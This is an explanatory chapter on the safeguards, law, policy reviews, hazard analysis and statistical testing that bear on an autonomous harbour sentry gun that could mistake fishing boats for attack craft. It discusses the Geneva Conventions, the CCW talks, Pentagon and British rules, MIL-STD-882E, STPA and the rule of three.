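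A fence keeps out most people who would wander into the area, and a solid enough one also keeps out livestock and deer. It does not stop deserters, thieves or the gun's own maintenance crew, and bullets can travel far beyond it. Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), quoted in Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots*, notes that civilians can enter a weapon's area of operations and that a combatant inside it can surrender or be wounded. A fence does not protect that combatant. At sea, a floating barrier can close a harbour mouth but not a fishing ground.

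The navy could instead switch the gun on only when few people fish, say from midnight to four in the morning. If attacks are spread evenly over the day, about 17 of the year's 100 attackers will come during those hours. With one sensor, and a wrongful engagement counted as ten times as bad as a missed attacker, the gun is worth switching on only if fishermen make fewer than about 165 passes in those hours all year, which is less than 1 per cent of their traffic. The few boats out at that time may also be in trouble, hurrying in late or drifting without power. Attackers who learn the schedule can come when the gun is off.

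A fishing corridor, a marked lane into which the gun cannot fire, works better in theory. Suppose that fishing boats stay inside it on 95 per cent of their passes and that all the attackers stay outside. The gun will then engage 99 attackers and 10 fishing boats a year, which by the navy's weighting is about as bad as having no gun. If half the attackers use the corridor, the result is about 50 per cent worse than having no gun. The corridor also has to lead to the fishing grounds, which shift as the fish move.

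A register of local boats, combined with trackers, could make the arrangement workable. If it clears nine out of ten of the fishing boats outside the corridor, the gun will hit about one a year, and total harm will fall to roughly a ninth of what it would be without a gun. This again assumes that the failures are independent. A boat that loses electrical power may drift out of the corridor and stop transmitting at the same time, so the register could miss the boats that most need it. Visiting boats may not be registered. As with identification friend or foe (IFF), the navy should not treat a missing match as evidence of hostility.

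Warning a boat before firing gives a lost crew the chance to turn round, but only if they notice and understand the warning. Non-lethal force depends less on the crew's cooperation. The navy might stop a boat by dropping floating lines that tangle its propeller. If disabling a fishing boat is a tenth as bad as missing an attacker, and the lines stop attackers as reliably as gunfire would, the certainty needed before acting falls from 91 per cent to about 9 per cent. A single alarm from the one-sensor gun, which is right 33 per cent of the time, would then be enough. Most alarms would still be false, but most of the fishermen would survive. Some might die, because a small boat without an engine can capsize in a storm. An attacker stopped close to a ship may also still set off explosives.

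Automatic shutdown limits the damage from a fault that other safeguards have missed. If the gun locks itself after two engagements until a person resets it, the faulty software update will hit at most two fishing boats, even if nobody is watching. The gun can also lock itself when alarms become unusually frequent. With one sensor, the harbour averages less than one alarm a day, so three in an hour suggest a raid, a fault or a fleet running from a storm, and a person should find out which. But automatic shutdown doesn't prevent the first wrongful shot. An attacker could also send two cheap decoys to lock the gun before the real attack, and raising the limit enough to defeat this tactic would allow more accidents.

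### Several safeguards at once

The American C-RAM rocket-defence gun, a land-based relative of the Phalanx ship gun, combines several such limits. As the system is usually described, radar detects an incoming round, and software uses its path to calculate where it will land. The gun is meant to engage only rounds heading for the area it defends. Its crew can block fire in chosen directions, for example towards housing or a helicopter landing site. An operator checks for friendly aircraft before allowing the gun to fire, although how much the operator must do depends on the mode. Shells that miss explode in the air, so fewer land intact on the surrounding town.

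Each safeguard covers a weakness in another. The system can tell a mortar round from a helicopter by its calculated path in nearly all cases, and the operator may catch an exception. If both fail, blocking the gun from firing in certain directions may still protect an aircraft near the landing site. If the gun fires correctly but misses, its self-destructing shells reduce the danger to people below, though fragments still fall.

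The operator is probably the weakest safeguard because an incoming mortar round leaves only seconds to decide. If a helicopter is missing from the radar picture, both the software and the operator may fail to detect it, so they are not independent checks. The crew can reduce this risk by agreeing on flight routes with pilots in advance, the kind of early safeguard CNA recommends.

Like C-RAM, the harbour gun could have an operator, self-destructing shells and directions in which it cannot fire. C-RAM can also recognise its targets by how they move, because hardly anything harmless flies like a mortar round. That method would not work for the harbour gun, because a fishing boat hurrying home can move exactly like an attack craft.

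## What law and policy require when a target may be a civilian

The navy will sometimes have to decide whether to fire on a boat without knowing whether it is hostile. The law of war does not require certainty before firing, but it gives civilians the benefit of the doubt. These legal duties fall on people, not on the weapon, so the officers who write an autonomous gun's target profile and choose its position have to decide in advance how it will treat a doubtful contact.

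### The presumption of civilian status

Under the principle of distinction, armed forces may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds more than 170 states, requires armed forces to treat a person as a civilian when they are in doubt. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools.

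Under Article 57, whoever plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not. They must also choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians low. "Feasible" generally means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

Better equipment can make more checks feasible. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, some targeting experts hope software could compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. At the harbour, software could compare each contact with the list of boats that went out that morning. A navy that has such a list can hardly argue that checking it is impossible.

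An accidental engagement does not necessarily break these rules. If an officer reasonably but wrongly believes that a boat is hostile, firing on it does not legally count as making civilians the object of an attack. Skipping an easy check, however, may breach Article 57 even if the boat turns out to be carrying explosives.

The Protocol protects farmers more directly than fishermen, because most of its rules on attacks apply to warfare that may affect civilians on land. At sea, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions", and much of the remaining protection comes from customary law. Navies also consult the San Remo Manual, a non-binding restatement of the law of naval warfare that a group of experts published in the 1990s. It lists small coastal fishing boats among the vessels exempt from attack and includes a presumption, in case of doubt, that an exempt vessel is not contributing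 to military action. These provisions help a boat much less when the navy has not recognised it as a fishing boat.

The United States has never ratified the Protocol. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* used to state that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. The Pentagon reversed this position in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The new wording doesn't specify how strong that information must be, so it could support either a strict standard or a fairly weak one.

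### How much doubt is too much

None of these rules contains a percentage, but a gun that fires automatically must have some threshold, even an unwritten one. States do not apply "in case of doubt" literally. A literal reading would forbid every shot, because no sensor gives certainty. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment, and does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops.

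A UN tribunal took a different approach in 2003, when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the sniping and shelling of civilians in Sarajevo. It asked whether someone with the attacker's information could reasonably have believed that the target was a combatant. Under guidance that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published in 2009, a force should be as certain as it reasonably can be in the circumstances, given how urgent the situation is and how much harm a mistake would do to either side.

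Under both the ICRC guidance and the cost rule for the harbour gun, the required certainty depends on how bad each kind of error is. But the cost rule can permit fire on a boat that is probably harmless. The table applies four possible readings of "doubt" to the three versions of the gun from the earlier calculations. The percentage under each version is the probability that a contact that triggers the gun is hostile.

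| Reading | Certainty needed | One sensor (33%) | Two sensors, half the errors shared (49%) | Two sensors, independent errors (98%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any doubt rules out firing | 100% | Hold fire | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| A wrongful engagement is ten times as bad as a missed attacker | 91% | Hold fire | Hold fire | Fire |
| The contact must be more likely hostile than not | Over 50% | Hold fire | Hold fire | Fire |
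| Every life counts equally, with 17 sailors at risk from an attacker and five people on a fishing boat | 23% | Fire | Fire | Fire |

The last reading is very hard to reconcile with a presumption of civilian status. A navy that fires when the probability that a boat is an attack craft is only 23 per cent attacks boats it has good reason to think are civilian, and the sailors it might save do not make those boats any less likely to be civilian. The presumption seems to require a probability above 50 per cent at the very least. Even that is probably too low, since a gun firing at boats that only just met it would attack almost as many fishing boats as attack craft.

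A commander could argue that the British declaration puts the safety of the force first. That is a serious argument when a boat is 500 metres from a crowded ship and ignoring every signal. It is a weaker reason to keep a gun on a low firing threshold all year, because most of the contacts it assesses will not be emergencies.

The gun with two independent sensors is right 98 per cent of the time over a year, but it could be wrong about most of the boats it fires on during a storm. Article 50 concerns the particular person the gun is about to fire on, so a good yearly average is not enough if the navy knows that storms cause mistakes. In bad weather, the navy could raise the threshold for firing or switch the gun off.

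Even a high confidence threshold does not replace the duty to verify the target. If an uncrewed boat could inspect the contact in time, the navy should send one, whatever percentage the software shows.

### Fishing boats and closed waters

Coastal fishermen had special protection at sea long before Additional Protocol I. In April 1898, American warships blockading Cuba captured two fishing boats, the Paquete Habana and the Lola. The Paquete Habana carried live fish, and its crew of three did not know about the war or the blockade until the squadron stopped them. The US government sold both boats at auction as prizes of war.

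In 1900 the US Supreme Court ruled that the captures were unlawful and ordered the government to pay the owners the proceeds with damages. The majority held that long custom exempted coastal fishing boats at work from capture, along with their crews and catch. The exemption did not cover boats that helped the enemy, such as by passing on information. Three justices dissented.

Hague Convention XI of 1907 put the exemption into a treaty. It covers boats used only for coastal fishing and small boats in local trade, and it ends as soon as they take any part in hostilities. The Argentine trawler Narwal would have lost this protection in 1982 by gathering intelligence, if it counted as a coastal boat at all. The convention also bars states from exploiting the harmless appearance of these boats for military purposes. Packing a fishing boat with explosives exploits that appearance and makes real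 fishing boats nearby look more suspicious.

Both the judgment and the convention concern capture, which leaves the crew alive. The San Remo Manual extends the exemption to cover attack, provided a fishing boat is innocently employed in its normal role, submits to inspection and obeys orders to stop or move out of the way. On the gun's display, a crew that never heard an order may look the same as one that refused to obey it.

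Ocean-going trawlers fall outside the special exemption, but they are still civilian vessels, and a navy may not attack one unless its use makes it a military objective.

According to the San Remo Manual, a state at war cannot escape its legal duties by declaring an exclusion zone, and the same law applies inside the zone as outside. The zone must be no larger and last no longer than military necessity requires, and the state must publicly announce its boundaries and restrictions. The US Navy's handbook on the law of naval operations likewise says that a protected vessel does not lose its protection by "crossing an imaginary line drawn in the ocean".

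A boat's presence in a zone can still be useful evidence of hostility, but only if nearly all the fishermen know about the zone and can stay out of it. The navy would have to establish both for its own harbour.

### Guns outside a war

Outside armed conflict, human rights law sets a stricter standard. Force must be necessary and proportionate, and officials may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life, according to Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025). UN principles from 1990 allow firearms mainly against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. In war, someone can be a lawful target for being an enemy soldier, but in peacetime, crossing a closed border strip does not by itself threaten anyone. A gun that shoots everyone who crosses would therefore be unlawful even if it never mistook a deer for a person.

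In 2001, the European Court of Human Rights upheld Germany's convictions of former East German leaders over killings at the inner German border. The court described the effect of the border's mines and self-firing devices as automatic and indiscriminate, and found that their use had flagrantly violated rights in East Germany's own constitution. The judgment does not concern accidents, but the objection to the weapons' automatic effect would apply equally to a farmer who accidentally touched a trigger wire.

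Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons could not meet the human rights standard at all, because they cannot read intentions or calm a situation. It also suggests that people may behave differently in front of a machine. Someone who does not know how to respond to it might show fear, which the software could mistake for a threat. The argument is strong for sentry guns aimed at people, but it has little force against guns that can fire only at incoming missiles, because missiles carry no people.

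The applicable legal standard can be disputed. The US government attacks boats that it says belong to drug cartels, and it says it is in an armed conflict with those cartels. If there is no armed conflict, the people aboard are criminal suspects, and American forces could lawfully kill them only to stop an imminent threat to life, not for carrying cocaine.

Courts have also ruled on automatic guns on private land. In Bird v Holbrook (1828), an English court held the owner of a walled garden near Bristol liable for an injury caused by his spring gun. Thieves had taken valuable tulips from the garden, so he set up a gun that fired when anyone touched a wire. He put up no notice because he hoped to catch the thief. In 1825 a young man climbed the wall to fetch a neighbour's stray peahen, and the gun badly wounded his knee. By the time of the ruling, Parliament had banned most spring guns, with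 an exception for guns that protect a house at night.

The lack of notice was important to the decision in that case. Eight years earlier, in Ilott v Wilkes, another English court had refused damages to a man who entered a wood knowing that it contained spring guns. Closed zones rest on similar reasoning, that a person who enters knowing of the danger accepts it.

The Iowa Supreme Court relied on a different principle in Katko v Briney (1971). Burglars had repeatedly broken into an unoccupied farmhouse, so the owners tied a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from its trigger to the bedroom door. Marvin Katko, who was looking for old bottles and jars, opened the door and lost much of his lower leg. The court upheld a $30,000 award to him, even though the owners had posted no-trespassing signs. It held that owners may not use a device to do what they could not lawfully do in person, such as shoot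 a man for stealing jars.

Neither case binds an army, and in war a sentry may shoot people whom a homeowner may not. But the Iowa principle carries over quite well, and it implies that the navy should let its gun do only what a sailor standing beside it could lawfully do. What is lawful depends on what this imaginary sailor can see. A sailor with ordinary eyesight might notice the nets and hold fire, while one with only the gun's radar and thermal camera might reasonably shoot. The spring-gun cases favour assuming ordinary eyesight, because the owners had chosen not to be there.

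### What protection animals have

The law protects livestock mostly as property. A farmer's cow is a civilian object, so an army may not deliberately attack it without a military reason. Additional Protocol I also lists livestock among the things civilians need to survive, but that rule forbids attacks meant to deprive people of them, so it does not cover an accidental shot.

Wild animals have even less protection. The Protocol prohibits warfare that is intended or likely to cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the natural environment. The damage must meet all three conditions, and a sentry gun that kills a deer every week falls far short of this threshold. The ICRC considers each part of the natural environment a civilian object unless it becomes a military objective. The principle of distinction would then apply to a deer, but not all states accept this view.

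The US Department of Defense's definition of an unintended engagement covers objects as well as persons, so mistakenly shooting a cow should count as one. This definition may protect animals more than the treaties do, because designers have to work to reduce such accidents. Counting animals also makes sense for human safety, since a gun that misidentifies cattle as infiltrators may also misidentify the person herding them.

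### Who has to approve the weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The state must do this weapons review while it studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon. The review is internal, so the state appoints the reviewers and need not publish the result. The United States is not a party but conducts its own reviews.

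Lawyers reviewing a weapon consider its normal or expected use. This suits a rifle, which works in much the same way everywhere. But a sentry gun may be lawful between two fences around an ammunition depot and unlawful on a breakwater with 20,000 fishing passes a year. A useful review would approve the gun for particular places and targets, and the navy would need another review before moving it.

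Software updates raise the same problem because they can change what a gun treats as a target. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the December 2025 draft from the Geneva talks, would have had states review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, but it left states to judge what counts as significant.

Faster reviews may be less thorough. A Pentagon memorandum of 28 September 2026 says that legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that once a system has passed a safety review for a particular use, the services may review it again only if a significant change has made it riskier. Ten days may be enough if the tests are good, but a service could easily treat a new coast as the same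 use, even though its birds and boats differ from those the software has encountered.

#### Senior review in the United States

Most American autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials under Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. Two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review a weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group reviews it again before forces field it. The weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard does not require a person to approve each shot, and the appropriate level depends on the weapon and its use.

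The directive exempts some supervised weapons from senior review if they defend staffed bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks and target equipment rather than people. The harbour gun could well qualify, because it targets boats and a sailor watches it. It would still need a legal review, but senior officials might never examine it. The exemption makes sense for Phalanx firing at missiles, but it is harder to justify for a gun that fires at boats, which usually have people aboard.

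The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. A section of the 2026 defence act covers notification of such waivers, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has said very little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through it.

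The presidential memorandum of June 2026 set an early September deadline for updating the directive. Officials were still working on the update later that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian account of a Washington Post investigation. The 2023 version still appears to be the only public one. It is unknown whether the update will keep the senior reviews or the exemption for base defence.

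In the memorandum, the White House wants to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also wants AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which would be a good standard for the harbour gun if the sailor had enough time to act. It also orders a yearly review of the directive.

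Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, worried that the deadline was too short. In a letter of 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked how the update would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets. He warned that the United States could lose access to bases in a foreign country after an accident there. An enemy would then have a reason to trick a weapon into firing on the host country's people.

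The Pentagon has revised its targeting doctrine. According to NDTV, the unpublished text of April 2026 envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too much on AI. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Phalanx does both in its automatic mode, so the official's statement can be true only if the department does not count Phalanx in that mode as AI.

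#### Britain's rules for military AI

Britain's rules are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. They cover military AI from office software to weapons. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, keep records of what it can and cannot do, and refer the more serious risks upwards. Weapons also need a review under Article 36.

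British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. As with the American wording, it is unclear whether a sailor with a stop button would be enough. JSP 936 also requires the responsible officer to keep monitoring the system after it enters service, which can reveal problems that a single legal review can miss. But it covers only AI, so it might not apply to a gun that uses a simple fixed rule to fire on anything small and fast, even though such a gun might be more dangerous to fishermen than one with recognition software.

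### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. On 4 September 2026 their group of experts agreed by consensus on the elements of a possible instrument. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, summarised the elements at a later meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They include a description of the weapons, prohibitions based on the existing law of war, a requirement for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility.

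The final text was weaker than earlier drafts. The United States and Russia succeeded in removing a requirement that a person verify targets identified by AI, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which also relies on The Washington Post. The final text also dropped a provision on ethics and requirements that the weapons work "predictably" and "reliably". Adevărul reports that the final changes took about 15 hours of closed-door talks and that smaller delegations could not keep up. Austria told the later meeting that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental.

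Even without the deleted provision on human verification, Article 57 requires parties to Additional Protocol I to do everything feasible to verify a target. It does not settle whether a machine may do the verifying. The deleted provision would have settled this for the harbour gun by requiring a sailor to look at each boat before the gun fired.

Washington's wish to remove the word "reliably" is also odd, because three months earlier the White House had told the Pentagon to make sure that its AI was reliable. The American delegation may have objected only to an international rule on reliability.

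The ICRC asked states to keep the language on predictability and reliability and to add two further rules. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, including any weapon triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact". That wording closely follows the treaty definition of an antipersonnel mine. The ban would rule out a sentry gun that fires by itself on anyone near a border fence. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not put civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers at significant risk.

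Its other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. The bus is a military objective only while it carries them, so a weapon launched during that time could hit the bus after it has returned to civilian use. A warship's status does not change in this way.

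At the harbour, this rule would let the gun attack purpose-built attack craft but not a fishing boat full of explosives, which is military only because of its use. Attackers would notice this and could switch to disguised boats. A person would have to decide whether to fire on those, which seems right, since they are the hardest for sensors to distinguish from innocent boats. But the rule only limits which targets the navy may assign to the gun, so the system could still misidentify a fishing boat as an attack craft.

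Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It told the September meeting that existing law fully covers these weapons, that states should choose their own forms of human control, and that autonomy could reduce harm in war. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that bans weapons that lack meaningful human control and weapons that target people. It would prefer negotiations in a forum that decides by vote, because a single state can block consensus under the CCW.

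Russia is right that existing law applies, and using a gun that fires on fishermen without feasible checks would already be unlawful. But the law lets each state decide, usually in secret, how much doubt about a target is acceptable when its weapons fire. Outsiders could much more easily check compliance with a rule that requires a person to look at the target or limits the gun to certain types of target.

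The November review conference did not decide whether any instrument should be a binding protocol, and the experts have until 2028 to make a recommendation, Anews reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately, which 163 of them had urged in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

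## Testing and risk analysis before deployment

Lawyers and senior officials can judge the harbour gun only on the evidence they receive, so the navy has to gather it before anyone loads the gun. A good assessment begins with the people and boats that use the harbour.

### Finding out who passes

For at least a year, a survey team records every boat that crosses the area the gun covers, along with the time, the weather and what the crew was doing. These details are more useful than the yearly total. Of 20,000 fishing passes in a year, perhaps only 200 are boats running home ahead of a storm, but those may cause most of the gun's mistakes. A team that works only in summer might see none of them.

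Short surveys can also miss rare visitors. If a certain kind of boat turns up at random about once a month, a one-month survey has a 37 per cent chance of missing it, and a one-year survey has less than one chance in 100,000. Even a one-year survey can miss a race that takes place every other summer, or the strangers who arrive when fish become scarce elsewhere. Skippers can describe such visits in an afternoon, so the team should interview them as well as count boats.

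The team should not rely on the gun's own radar, because it can lose wooden skiffs among the waves, and those skiffs would then be missing from the count and every later test. On a land border, a team would look for farmers at planting and harvest, friendly patrol routes, and deer in the mating season, when they move more.

Hostile approaches are much harder to count. The harbour example assumes 100 a year, but many real harbours have never had one, so a navy has to guess the number from intelligence. It should repeat its calculations with several guesses, because a guess ten times too high will make the gun look far more useful than it is.

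### Rating the hazards

American weapons programmes rate hazards using MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012). A hazard is a condition that could lead to unintended death, injury, damage or harm to the environment. The programme team lists the hazards from the gun's hardware, software, users and location, and gives each one a severity and a probability.

Severity runs from Catastrophic, which includes any death, down to Negligible. Probability runs from Frequent to Improbable, with a separate level, Eliminated, for hazards that no longer exist. A matrix assigns each combination of severity and probability a High, Serious, Medium or Low risk. The table applies these definitions to the harbour gun, assuming it stays in service for 20 years.

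| Hazard | Severity | Probability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one-sensor gun fires on 200 fishing boats a year | Catastrophic | Frequent | High |
| A better gun fires on one fishing boat a decade | Catastrophic | Occasional or higher | High |
| A faulty circuit fires at a passing boat, which is unlikely but possible | Catastrophic | Remote | Serious |
| The same fault after a redesign makes it extremely unlikely | Catastrophic | Improbable | Medium |
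| The gun shoots a seal every week | Negligible | Frequent | Medium |

The scale is too coarse to distinguish one dead fisherman from 290 dead airline passengers, and it gives the same rating to killing a seal every week and to a human death that nobody expects to happen. It is good enough for deciding which hazards to work on first, but it is little help in choosing between two guns rated High when one kills far more people than the other.

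The rating can also depend on the unit of measurement. The standard generally defines Improbable as less than one in a million, and the accompanying descriptions refer to the life of an item. If an engineer instead measures the risk per pass and finds that it is just under one in a million, the hazard seems to be Improbable and the risk Medium. But the gun will assess 400,000 fishing passes over its 20-year life, so it has about a one in three chance of firing on at least one boat. That could reasonably count as Occasional, which makes the risk High. The standard requires programmes to record the numerical definitions they use, so a reviewer can at least find this kind of mistake.

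Once the team has rated the hazards, it looks for ways to reduce them. The Department of Defense ranks these by how effective they are:

1. Choose a design that removes the hazard, such as a gun that physically cannot point at the fishing lane.
2. Change the design to make harm rarer or milder, for example by firing propeller-tangling lines instead of bullets.
3. Add a device that interrupts an accident, such as a lock after two engagements.
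4. Add an alarm.
5. Rely on signs, procedures and training.

Programmes should avoid relying on the last group alone when a hazard could kill, and training and warnings cannot move a hazard to Eliminated. A sailor with a stop button is therefore a fairly weak safeguard, and giving flyers to fishermen is a weaker one.

The standard also grades software by how much control it has. Software that can fire a gun with no chance of intervention goes in the top category, and software that leaves time for an independent safeguard to act goes in the second. When a mistake could kill, both categories require the most demanding checks, so adding a supervisor does not excuse the contractor from them. These checks cover the software's requirements, design and code as well as its behaviour in tests.

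AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, an unofficial guide to American defence procurement, explains that safety assessments must include hazards from AI and autonomous weapons. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), a presentation by two Pentagon officials, reports that a September 2023 amendment to the standard carried out part of the Pentagon's plan to reduce civilian harm. It adds that a technical group had since found 62 gaps in the standard, and that officials were considering whether to revise it or adopt a non-government one.

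### Tracing unsafe commands

A hazard list can omit accidents in which nothing breaks. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find them. Analysts first state which losses they want to prevent, such as a dead fisherman or a sunken ship. They then draw a diagram of who or what gives commands to the gun and what information comes back. Finally, they use four standard prompts to ask how each command could cause a loss.

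| How a command can be unsafe | The gun's command to fire | The sailor's command to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | An attack craft gets through | The gun fires on a fishing boat that the sailor took for an attacker |
| Giving it does harm | The gun fires on a fishing boat | The sailor stops the gun during a real attack |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The gun fires before its warning has finished playing | The stop takes effect after the first burst |
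| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The gun keeps firing at a boat that has turned away | The stop lapses after a minute, with the boat still in range |

Finally, the analysts ask why each of these might happen. The sailor's stop could come too late because the display lags behind the radar, because the button requires confirmation, or because the gun returned to automatic mode after a power cut and nobody noticed. Each reason leads to a requirement that engineers can test. For instance, a stop must take effect within half a second and remain in force until a person cancels it.

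In 2003 an American officer ordered Patriot launchers back to ready without realising that they would then fire by themselves. Analysts applying STPA to that order would have asked what "ready" does in each of Patriot's modes. This is easier to see in hindsight, however, and analysts who did not know how crews used the standby setting might not have thought to include the order.

The diagram can extend beyond the control room. The officer who writes the target profile, the contractor who sends software updates and the harbour master who supplies the list of departures all belong on it. If that list arrives an hour late, the gun may fire on a boat that the harbour master has already cleared.

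System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can show that a late stop would kill someone, but it does not produce probabilities, so the navy has to test the gun to learn how often late stops occur.

### What a clean trial proves

Suppose a navy runs an autonomous gun for eight weeks with its firing circuit disconnected. Fishing boats make 3,000 passes, and the software never classes one as hostile. This is weaker evidence that the gun is safe around fishing boats than it seems.

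If the true false alarm rate is p and the passes are independent, the chance of n passes without an error is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Statisticians look for the highest p at which a clean trial would still have a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

The rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate at about 3 divided by n after n trials without an error. After 3,000 such trials, the bound is 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a weapon that encountered 20,000 fishing boats a year would fire on 20 of them.

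| Clean passes | Time at this harbour | Upper bound on the error rate | Fishing boats hit at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Under a week | 1 in 100 | 200 a year |
| 3,000 | 8 weeks | 1 in 1,000 | 20 a year |
| 60,000 | 3 years | 1 in 20,000 | 1 a year |
| 600,000 | 30 years | 1 in 200,000 | 1 a decade |

A gun that passes the eight-week trial may never hit anyone, but it could also hit as many as 20 boats a year. To show that the gun should hit no more than one boat a decade, the navy would need to see about 600,000 boats go by without an error, which is 30 years of traffic. A single error among them would raise that limit to about 1.6 boats a decade.

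Trials are much better at detecting an unreliable gun. The one-sensor version, which classes 1 per cent of fishing boats as hostile, would raise about four false alarms in an ordinary week and have only a 2 per cent chance of raising none. A navy would find it hard to justify skipping even a one-week trial.

The rule also assumes that the passes are independent and resemble those that boats will make after deployment. If only 60 boats made the 3,000 passes, the navy has in effect run only 60 trials for errors that depend on the hull, and as many as 5 per cent of visiting boats might set the gun off every time they pass.

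A representative sample of 3,000 passes would also include only about 30 boats running from a storm. If the gun fired on none of them, the upper bound on its rate of mistaken fire in storms would still be roughly 10 per cent, or 20 boats in the year's 200 storm passes. A clean trial would therefore not rule out a gun that never makes a mistake in good weather but fires on a tenth of the boats fleeing a storm.

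### Ways round the 30 years

Simulation is the cheapest way to get more passes. A computer can generate 600,000 of them in a few days, in any weather. But a clean result gives the error rate in the simulated harbour, and it applies to the real one only if the programmers have included whatever would cause the gun to misidentify a boat. If nobody knew that stacked crab traps can look like a machine gun on a thermal camera, the simulated boats won't carry any. Engineers can check part of this by simulating a week that the sensors recorded and comparing the simulation with the recording. Simulation is most useful for finding faults, because a fault that appears there is worth investigating even if the simulation is inaccurate in other ways.

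The navy could also concentrate on hard cases. If all the gun's errors occur among the 1 per cent of passes made in storms, 6,000 error-free storm passes are as informative as 600,000 ordinary ones. Waiting for 6,000 storm passes would still take 30 years, but the navy could hire fishing crews to race towards the entrance 20 times a day and finish in 300 days. This works only if the navy has correctly guessed which cases are hard. Hired boats on a calm sea also lack the waves, spray and failing radios that make a real storm confusing, and no responsible navy would pay crews to go out in one.

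Running the gun with firing disabled exposes it to real boats, birds and weather, so testers do not have to guess what it will encounter. The navy could leave disabled guns at 30 similar harbours and record 600,000 passes in a year. Someone would have to identify every contact, but counting false alarms only requires checking the contacts that the gun would have fired on. Applying the results to an armed gun means assuming that people would behave the same way around it. After the first killing, frightened crews may switch off their lights or run for home when they see a patrol boat, and the trial would not have recorded this behaviour. The trial also does not show what the gun does after its first burst, when there is smoke in the air and debris in the water.

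A manufacturer may also offer evidence from similar systems. If the gun has operated through 500,000 passes in another country without an accidental firing, analysts should consider that record but give each pass less weight than a local one. They could count each foreign pass as a tenth of a local pass, making the record equivalent to 50,000 local passes, but the tenth is a guess. The foreign evidence is most relevant to parts that do not depend on the surroundings, such as the firing circuit, and least relevant to recognition software.

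Finally, the navy can deploy the gun in stages. For the first few months, a sailor approves every shot while the computer records what it would have done alone. Next, the gun fires by itself only during confirmed raids, and later perhaps at night. Each stage provides evidence for the next, as long as the early conditions resemble the later ones and the navy is willing to go back a stage when something goes wrong. But once the gun fires by itself, staged deployment becomes an experiment on fishermen who have not agreed to take part, so the navy should use the methods described above first.

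### Updates and new harbours

All this evidence applies only to the software version and location tested. If an update changes how the gun recognises boats, the gun is statistically a new one with no record. Retraining can fix one error but leave or create another. In the radar tests, for example, extra training examples corrected the mistakes about kingfishers but not those about seagulls.

If the navy has stored the raw sensor data from its trials, it can run new software on those recordings overnight. But developers will be tempted to adjust the software until it does well on them, and a good result then shows only that the software has been fitted to those recordings. The navy should withhold some recordings from the developers for testing, and replace them once several versions of the software have passed.

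Moving an autonomous gun to a new site changes the boats and birds it encounters and the background behind them. ARI, an American group that campaigns for rules on AI, gives the example of the Project Maven software, whose training images came mainly from the Middle East and Afghanistan. Analysts who tried to use it to follow refugees after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 found it of little use until they added satellite images of Ukraine. The failure only delayed the analysts, because nobody was relying on the software to fire a weapon.

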